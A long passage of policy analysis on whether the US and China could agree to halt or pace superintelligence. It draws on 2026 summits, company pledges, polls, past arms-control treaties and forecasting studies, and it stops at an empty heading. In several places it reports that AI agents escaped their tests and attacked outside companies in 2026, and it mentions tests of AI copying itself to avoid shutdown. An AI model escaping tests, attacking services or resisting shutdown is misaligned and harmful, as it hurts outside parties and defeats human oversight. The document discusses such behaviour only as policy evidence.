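Hardly anyone disputes that an agreement to prevent superintelligence is politically infeasible today, and MIRI concedes this in its own proposal. But that is weak evidence about next year, and it's no reason to stop trying to persuade people.

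The claim about what governments will do later is a forecast. One sceptic compares an AI pause to abolishing the Electoral College, which Congress and the states could do but almost certainly won't, and thinks voters' dislike of AI is "a mile wide and an inch deep". A critic of Yudkowsky adds that governments did little about climate change even after scientists agreed on it. But one commenter observes that people outside Silicon Valley readily accept that machines much smarter than humans would be dangerous. The commenter says these people don't believe anyone will build such machines, but mass unemployment could change their minds quickly. Another expects visible job losses and AI systems that seem like strange people to create the political will.

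Friedman makes this argument against Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He reports that its authors individually give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening. They also give an adopted deal only about even odds of lasting ten years, which implies a 2 to 8% chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it working for a decade. Friedman objects that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He's right that the scenario can't show the change is likely, but testing whether the plan would work if governments tried it requires assuming that they try.

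The claim that an agreement would fail even with political will is mostly about enforcement. Yudkowsky's critic says, for example, that Russia could avoid chip controls by spreading training over tens of thousands of ordinary servers. If it had 50,000, each a hundredth as fast as an H100 and running at half speed, they would need about 63 years to repeat the largest training run of 2025, even ignoring the delays of connecting them over long distances, but only 46 days to pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Russia could therefore break this very strict limit with ordinary servers, but they would be a poor way to build superintelligence unless methods improve a great deal.

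The events most likely to frighten governments into an agreement, such as mass unemployment or an AI system that escapes and does serious damage, will probably come when AI is already very capable. By then, chip controls may no longer be enough. The halt supporter on LessWrong therefore wants people to argue for treaties now, so that officials will already know the idea and have a draft to work from when something frightening happens.

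## What governments, the public and past treaties show

The American and Chinese presidents met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments have started a dialogue and promised each other a way to report accidents, but neither has agreed to limit how capable its AI systems become.

### Three summits in one year

Trump visited Beijing in May. The following week, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead both this dialogue and the trade talks. They held the first AI session during trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. A tariff dispute could therefore easily interrupt the AI talks.

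Xi came to Washington later that month. The two sides agreed to exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with another round by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both sides' statements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", so his government calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, and an American official who uses the term may only mean today's chatbots.

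An exchange of views doesn't oblige anyone to change anything. The channel is more concrete, but VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* notes that neither government has said what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether "incident" covers a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash. The channel could still help prevent a war. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid on their own, Washington would need a quick way to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But the channel would not slow the development of such agents.

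In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

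Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says only that the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

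TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. Even a precise version would be a red line on only one use of AI, so a government could comply with it and still train superintelligence.

| Step in 2026 | What it commits anyone to | How anyone would check |
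|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | Both sides know whether the meetings happen |
| Incident channel, September | Setting up a way to report incidents, which neither side has defined | No method announced |
| Military understanding, November | Keeping humans involved in major military decisions | No method announced |
| White House accord, 29 September | American companies adopt internal controls and outside audits | Auditors, without legal force |

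### What each government says it wants

Trump's statements about AI have been inconsistent. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards, he said that he and Xi had not spent much time on it and had mostly talked about his new name for it. In Shenzhen, he told Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). But within about a day, he was speaking of "joint guardrails" with China and "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

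Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump would accept reasonable rules, "but not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins".

Trump seems willing to accept rules that would do little harm to American interests and that he negotiates himself with Xi, which would explain much of the apparent contradiction in these remarks. A halt would not meet the first condition, because AI companies would lose much of their value. Plan A would let the economy grow, but it would require American companies to publish their methods and admit Chinese auditors. A few red lines on military use or bioweapons would meet both conditions, and the two governments have begun to discuss those subjects.

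Bessent is more consistent. He says that the United States is ahead and must stay ahead, and that American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he calls China "probably many years behind" in chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, believes this confidence makes it easier for Trump to approve talks. It probably also makes Trump less willing to accept a limit, because he has little reason to stop a race he expects to win.

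China's statements are more favorable to regulation but hardly more specific. Xi has called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* wants the United Nations to have the central role. Trump would presumably call that globalist regulation, so the two governments may disagree about where to negotiate before they discuss what to limit.

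If Xi meant his phrase literally, it could rule out building superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. If Wang is right, a government that insists on permanent human control must stop before building one. China hasn't drawn that conclusion in its published statements, and Chinese companies continue to develop more capable models. Negotiators can build on the phrase, but it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept a halt.

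The two governments are also fighting over the hardware that inspectors would have to count. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Under MIRI's agreement or Plan A, China would have to reveal how many chips it owns and where they are. It has good reason to refuse while the United States could use that information to tighten its export controls. But the United States could also offer to relax those controls if China admitted inspectors.

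Much of the present goodwill between the US and China depends on Trump and Xi. The Straits Times reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029, the year the two countries make their first deal in the Plan A story. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but a successor can abandon it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal.

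Some members of Congress want far more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, responded to Wang's essay by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump's party lost ground in the midterm elections that month, but Yun Sun, who directs the China programme at the Stimson Center in Washington, told VOA that she did not expect the result to change China's view of American policy much. Congress can hold hearings and investigations but can't negotiate with Beijing.

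### What the companies have accepted

Company leaders now often say that AI should develop more slowly or under closer supervision. One way to judge these statements is by what each leader has promised to do if competitors do nothing.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked only for tools to control the pace of AI development, so signing it did not commit them to building less.

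Amodei went somewhat further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed about pacing the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. It also reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", but the post did not commit xAI to anything.

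Evaluators would make a company more honest about its models, and governments could learn from their reports. But their presence would not limit capability. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep both promises and still train the largest models they can afford. Coordination, the second step, would directly affect the pace of development, but each company's support for it depends on what the others do.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has not endorsed even that. ETV Bharat reported in September that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Wang's warning two months later suggests that Meta's leaders disagree about the danger.

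On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that put some of these promises into a joint document. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody could enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It covers no Chinese company.

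The industry has accepted more inspection, but none of these promises limits how capable AI systems can be. The companies' support for coordination could still matter a lot if a government proposed a law or treaty. They would find it awkward to oppose limits that applied to every competitor after saying that only competition kept them from accepting limits.

### What voters say, and how much they care

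Polls find that large majorities of Americans favour restrictions on AI. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is shown to be safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation.

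The wording matters in both cases. Few people will object to waiting until something is safe if the question mentions no drawback. Gallup did mention one, slower development, which makes its result more convincing. But it didn't mention falling share prices, a Chinese lead or Chinese inspectors in American data centres, all of which opponents of a treaty would certainly bring up. The polls are good evidence that Americans dislike the idea of an unregulated race, but much weaker evidence that they would support a particular agreement after a year of argument about it.

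Both polls also predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped from their tests and attacked outside services, so support may well be stronger now.

Few voters put AI near the top of their concerns, though, which fits the sceptic's remark that opposition to AI is widespread but shallow. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without offering a list. In 2025 hardly anyone named AI, while many named the economy, immigration or the government itself. A politician would therefore have lost few votes by ignoring the 80%, but might have lost large donations by offending the AI companies.

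Weakly held opinions can strengthen quickly if people lose their jobs. Weak opinion can also help an agreement, because a president who wanted to sign one would not face a public already committed against it. Governments have negotiated many arms control treaties that most voters hardly noticed. But those governments had their own reasons for wanting the treaties, and the American government does not yet seem to want one on superintelligence.

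Chinese opinion may be quite different. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample, surveyed online, was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and the question was about everyday products, not superintelligence. Still, Xi probably faces less public pressure to slow AI than an American president does, and he doesn't have to win an election.

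### Giving up an advantage: 1946 and 1968

Past treaties can show how governments respond to technologies that frighten them. An earlier offer that failed may be the closest parallel to an American offer to stop scaling AI.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American delegate to the United Nations, proposed putting dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors, under an international authority. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would have stopped making them and given up its stock, but only after the authority was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors before then, and no country could have used a Security Council veto to avoid punishment for cheating.

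The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, destroying the bombs first and settling inspection later. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

An AI agreement could fail in the same way. China would be asked to reveal its chips and laboratories while it was behind, and it might suspect that the real purpose was to keep it behind. Each side would want the other to go first. MIRI's draft reduces this problem, since both countries would stop training together and either could block the Council's decisions. The problem would remain, though, because the United States would still enter the halt with more chips.

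In other ways the position is better than in 1946. Governments could now use satellites to find large data centres without anyone's permission. China's AI models are probably only months behind those of the United States, so it would give up less than the Soviet Union would have by agreeing to stop catching up. If Chinese leaders came to believe that a superintelligence might escape from the country that built it, which a bomb could not do, they would also have a reason Stalin lacked to accept a freeze.

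The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) succeeded where Baruch's plan failed, largely because it required less of the strongest states. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to share civilian technology and not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone else. They also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but all five still have nuclear weapons more than fifty years later.

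President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The treaty is part of the reason, because it gave each country some assurance that its neighbours were not building a bomb, which made it safer to go without one. Many countries also relied on the United States or the Soviet Union to protect them.

Supporters of an AI agreement often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because two hostile superpowers wrote it together. They could do so because it mainly restricted other countries. The equivalent for AI would be a deal in which the United States and China kept building and jointly stopped everyone else. That might be the easiest agreement for them to sign, but it would not prevent superintelligence. For that, the two leading countries would also have to stop trying to build it.

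The NPT is a better model for inspection, although its inspection system once failed seriously. Iraq belonged to the treaty and admitted inspectors to its declared sites while it ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work in countries that accept it. Governments had time to correct this failure, but an AI agreement might not survive a similar one.

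### Checking what others do: 1972 and 1987

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. The convention did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

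Soon after signing, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped run Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

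A ban on biological weapons resembles limits on AI research because both restrict work that is easy to hide behind legitimate activity. A laboratory that develops vaccines needs much of the same equipment as one that develops weapons, and a team looking for better training methods needs little more than computers and talented people. Frontier training is harder to hide as long as it needs huge data centres. The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is therefore a strong argument against an AI treaty that relies on promises, but a weaker one against a treaty that counts chips. The argument against counting chips would become stronger if better methods made dangerous training possible on a small cluster.

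Alibek's account also shows that a country can comply with a treaty and still not be trusted. The United States had stopped its biological weapons program, but without inspections it could not prove this to Moscow. An honest party to an AI agreement would have the same problem.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best record of the four. It limited CFCs, gases that were used in refrigerators and spray cans and that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As evidence grew and substitutes became available, they agreed to phase them out completely. Richer members paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed outside. Every UN member eventually joined, and the world has now phased out nearly all the substances the agreement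 originally covered.

Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production, which would be a weak check by itself, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising when they should have been falling. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions dropped again. An AI treaty would lack this check because a secret training run would leave no trace in the atmosphere.

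The companies' role is more encouraging for AI. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, resisted regulation for years, but in 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, which would bind its competitors and create a market for substitutes it could make. AI companies have already made the argument about competitors. The argument about substitutes is harder for them, because no substitute would do what superintelligence is expected to do. DuPont's customers did not care which gas cooled their refrigerators. Specialised AI tools, such as those for designing medicines, could replace some of the companies' lost income, but they won't satisfy a government that wants to dominate its rivals.

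Governments don't always wait for proof before signing a treaty. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled exactly what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, though the chemicals it restricted were fairly cheap to give up.

### How long agreement takes

| Agreement | Who gave up what | How members checked | From first serious draft or talks to legal force |
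|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The United States its bombs, after the Soviet Union had given up secrecy | An international authority with inspectors | Never in force |
| NPT | Most states gave up the bomb, and five kept it | Inspectors, with wider powers in many countries after 1997 | 4½ years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | All members gave up weapons that some thought of little use | Complaints to the Security Council | Almost 6 years |
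| Montreal Protocol | Producers gave up gases that they could replace | National figures and measurements of the air | 2 years |

The last column measures time from the American draft of August 1965 for the NPT, the British draft of July 1969 for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the opening of formal talks in December 1986 for the Montreal Protocol. Governments or scientists had been discussing each problem for years by then.

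If the United States and China began serious negotiations in January 2027, an agreement would come into force in early 2029 at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, in mid-2031 at the pace of the NPT, and in autumn 2032 at the pace of the Biological Weapons Convention. Only the Montreal pace would be fast enough for the crude halt in the Plan A story, and the forecasters who expect automated AI research soonest would consider even early 2029 late.

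A few frightened governments can move faster than a hundred. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It came into force that October. They had argued about a test ban for years, so they knew what each side would accept. They also left out underground tests, because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to detect them.

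This is a useful precedent for anyone who wants a draft ready before a crisis. It also suggests that if verification isn't ready, frightened leaders will probably agree to what they can already check and leave the rest for later. For AI, the rest could include secret research.

### How much of the sceptics' case survives

Few people who study the Chinese and US governments expect a binding agreement soon. Chan thinks a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Fudan University (2026) is more hopeful and calls the long-term prospects for cooperation between the two countries "promising", but cooperation could mean no more than the present dialogue. The Atlantic Council's September commentary *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises against counting them out.

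None of these forecasts gives a number. Plan A gives its own very demanding proposal a 3 to 15% chance, so by that estimate the chance that the two countries accept some binding limit on AI must be at least as high. It could be much higher for a narrow rule about military use and hardly any higher for a limit that would prevent superintelligence.

The evidence clearly supports the sceptics' view of the present. Neither government has proposed to limit the capability of its own AI, and Trump describes the race as one the United States can win. If he believes that, he is in the deadlock described earlier. The sceptics are also right that a great power may sign a ban and secretly break it on a large scale, at least when no one is allowed to inspect.

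Their broader claim, that states keep agreements only when someone forces them to, doesn't fit the history. Some NPT members, such as Germany and Japan, have the industry to build a bomb but haven't built one, and nobody threatened to bomb the factories that made CFCs. States have often kept agreements when they could see that others were doing the same and the burden was bearable. The four treaties don't show whether the leading countries would give up something as valuable as they believe superintelligence to be, because the nuclear powers kept their bombs, and the members of the other two treaties gave up things they could replace or do without.

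We also don't know how governments would respond to a bigger scare. OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its agents had attacked outside companies, and by late September Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The timing suggests that the attack helped, although the two governments had been planning to talk about AI since May. The response was quick for an event that killed nobody, but it was very small. A worse incident might lead to a real limit, as the Cuban missile crisis did for nuclear tests, or it might convince each government that it needed the most powerful AI to defend itself. Bessent already argues the latter about Chinese models.

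## Whose judgement should count on risk and on politics

Choosing between a halt, managed scaling and a narrower deal requires judgements about AI and about governments, and few people know much about both. Splitting the decision into smaller estimates lets people ask who knows something about each one.

### Three estimates

The main estimates are the risk of catastrophe without a deal (r₀), the risk under each deal (r), and the chance that governments adopt that deal if people push for it (p). The overall risk when people push for a deal is p × r + (1 − p) × r₀, so pushing for it lowers the risk by p × (r₀ − r).

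The numbers in this example are invented. The risk without a deal is 40%.

| Deal | Chance of adoption | Risk if adopted | Reduction in overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 5% | 5% | 1.75 points |
| Managed scaling | 15% | 20% | 3 points |
| Managed scaling, if it works less well | 15% | 35% | 0.75 points |

Governments are three times as likely to adopt managed scaling as the halt, so managed scaling does more good if it cuts the risk to below about 28%. It would therefore do more good than the halt if it cut the risk to 20%, but less if it cut the risk only to 35%.

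A treaty specialist who knew both deals' exact chances of adoption would still need to know how well managed scaling works to choose between them. An AI researcher who was certain of the 20% would also need to know the chances of adoption, because the halt would come out ahead if its chance were 9% instead of 5%.

Some disagreements don't affect the ranking. Someone who thinks both deals are ten times less likely than assumed here should still rank them the same way. The starting risk may not matter either. In the first two rows, the halt removes seven-eighths of the risk and managed scaling removes half. If they removed the same shares of a 1% risk, the reductions would be about 0.04 percentage points for the halt and 0.08 for managed scaling, so managed scaling would still be ahead. People who disagree widely about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree on which deal is better, though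 probably not on whether the benefits of either outweigh its drawbacks.

The example leaves out the effects of a failed campaign. If an unsuccessful push for a halt used up political will and raised the risk by one point, that would add 0.95 points of risk on average and reduce the average gain from pursuing a halt to only 0.8 points.

It also leaves some political judgement hidden in the risk figures. Suppose the halt's 5% risk comes from a 90% chance that it holds, with a 2% risk, and a 10% chance that it collapses, with a 32% risk. If arms control specialists showed that the chance of holding was only 50%, the risk under the halt would rise to 17%, and pushing for it would gain 1.15 points instead of 1.75.

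### Who has evidence on each estimate

| Estimate | Who has relevant evidence | What their record covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a deal | AI researchers, and people who know how AI companies make decisions | AI progress a few years ahead, but not extinction |
| Risk under a deal that holds | AI researchers and security engineers | Control of current models, but not of superintelligence |
| Chance that a deal holds | Arms control specialists, intelligence analysts and chip experts | Compliance with treaties on weapons and pollution, but not on AI |
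| Chance of adoption | Diplomats, political scientists and specialists on China | Political events in the near future, but no agreement like this one |

Nobody has a track record on the two hardest questions, which are whether a superintelligence would turn against people and whether rival powers would give up a technology they expected to decide which of them dominates.

Forecasts of adoption are shaky even for much weaker agreements. In January 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events, gave a 35% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, according to *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*. By August, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* put the chance that both would be party to such a treaty by 2030 at 16%. A country can sign a treaty without becoming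 party to it, which may explain some of the difference. Both forecasts would count a treaty that only monitored AI, so the chance of a halt must be lower than either figure.

### How an outsider can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a layperson who can't follow the technical arguments can choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: how well each expert argues and answers the other, how many other experts agree with each, what qualifications each has, what interests or biases might affect them, and how often each has been right before.

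People on both sides of this debate have interests that might bias them, but it is hard to judge how much weight to give those interests. Amodei's company would lose a great deal of money in a halt, so his opinion that a halt is infeasible deserves some suspicion. But he also says that AI is dangerous, and someone who sells AI has little reason to invent that unless he hopes to make it sound powerful. Campaigners also have a financial interest, because donors fund them in response to the danger they warn about.

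The number of experts who share a view is weaker evidence than it seems. Goldman points out that a hundred people who repeat one expert's opinion add nothing to it. Their agreement counts only if they would have objected had the expert been wrong. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting of leaders in existential-risk work gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would die out or permanently lose power by 2100. They know the arguments well, but most chose this work because the arguments worried them, and many have learned from each other. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same view separately.

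Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence of which experts to trust. Someone who knows no astronomy can still check whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer says it will. People have begun to keep such records for AI.

### What the 2022 tournament found

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament's 169 participants as experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. FRI paid them to forecast and to persuade each other.

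Few of the AI experts and superforecasters changed their minds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports their estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction before 2100. The median AI expert gave 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

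By 2025, FRI could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all of them short-term. It published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

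The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as weapons and clean energy. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. FRI also found no link between how accurate people had been and how likely they thought extinction was. So a layperson using Goldman's best kind of evidence would learn that the experts understood AI progress somewhat better, but not whose estimate of the danger to believe.

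### Why the two sides stayed apart

In the spring of 2023, FRI tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others worried about AI risk. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

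Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well. The two groups also agreed about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%.

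The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large animals that followed the arrival of humans on most continents. But the two sides were surprisingly close on the next thousand years, with the sceptics seeing a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity and the concerned group 40%.

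The 2025 scores therefore support the worried experts less than they first appear to. The superforecasters had underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, but superforecasters in the 2023 study already expected very powerful AI this century and still thought extinction unlikely. Faster progress does weaken their case in one respect, because it leaves society less time to adapt.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. But FRI expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7.

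One reader of the results thought the sceptics had the easier job, since they could point out that nothing like this had happened before, while the concerned group had to explain why the future would be different. Another replied that this doesn't excuse a weak argument, and that if smart people with good forecasting records hear a complicated case for weeks and hardly change their minds, the case probably isn't strong enough. That is a good reason for the concerned group to be less confident, but it would be a better one if the superforecasters' records had included questions about anything like extinction.

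### Newer surveys

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Respondents got different versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer to each version was 5% or 10%. Other answers depended heavily on wording. The researchers gave even odds of machines being able to do every task better than people by 2047, but they gave the same odds of machines being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer.

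FRI now collects monthly forecasts from a regular panel of experts, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes as having 339 members. In spring 2026 FRI repeated a question from the previous summer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a greater impact on society by 2040 than they had the summer before.

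In FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated in May and June 2026 how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or beat the best humans by then. So even within one panel, the estimated risk depends on how capable AI becomes, which most political experts cannot forecast for themselves.

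FRI also asked the panel about politics, and the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count as restricting a first release, because the models were already public, but it shows how quickly a political forecast can come to look cautious.

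Such surveys need careful reading. One question asked experts to predict what the rest of the panel would conclude, but *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's first account of the panel, presented their answers as ordinary probabilities. FRI corrected the account after readers noticed.

National security professionals are worried too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 of them, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. According to the institute's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and people who already cared about AI may have been more likely to respond. On the other hand, the survey closed before that summer's incidents with escaped AI agents.

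These people know about weighing national advantage against danger, though they have no special knowledge of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Among them, 61% thought the risk had reached or passed the level they would accept for American leadership in AI.

### Experts outside their own field

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgement on questions that belong to another field. One example in his 2019 paper of that name is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who insisted that large doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases, although medical researchers disagreed. A trespasser may lack the other field's evidence, its skills or both. Success in one field also makes people confident, and people who don't know a subject often can't tell what they are missing.

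Many questions need the evidence and methods of several fields, and whether to offer China a halt is clearly one of them. Ballantyne recommends that experts facing such questions be modest and work with people from the other fields. He doesn't say they should keep to their own subjects. He also considers how an expert who trespasses on another field might defend himself, by claiming that the other field has no relevant evidence, that evidence from his own field settles the question, or that his skills carry over.

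An AI researcher who calls a treaty impossible because no inspection could work is speaking at least partly within his field. Researchers know how fast methods improve and how easily someone could hide a training run, and both affect whether inspectors could enforce a deal. But if he means that Xi and an American president would never sign, he is outside his field, because he hasn't learned from training models what the Chinese leadership would accept in return for admitting inspectors.

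Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* is a more careful example of an AI researcher judging politics, which is outside his field. He argues from the history of treaties that governments must share an interest in the agreement and be able to verify that others comply. He admits that verification is especially hard for AI. He concludes only that treaties are worth trying, which doesn't require him to predict what any government will do.

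Policy experts also go beyond their expertise when they dismiss extinction as science fiction. They can fairly point out that many earlier predictions of doom were wrong, but they can't learn from that whether present training methods give AI systems goals that nobody intended. Someone who hasn't studied the experiments on this question can't dismiss their results. One respondent to the Institute for Security and Technology described the policy community as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Such people could easily believe a company that exaggerates the danger, or one that plays it down.

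The best defence of policy experts who judge AI risk is that nobody is an expert on it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. If they are right, an arms control specialist is as entitled to an opinion as an AI researcher. But the specialist could not then claim that the risk is small, because the same argument implies that nobody knows how large it is.

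### When to defer

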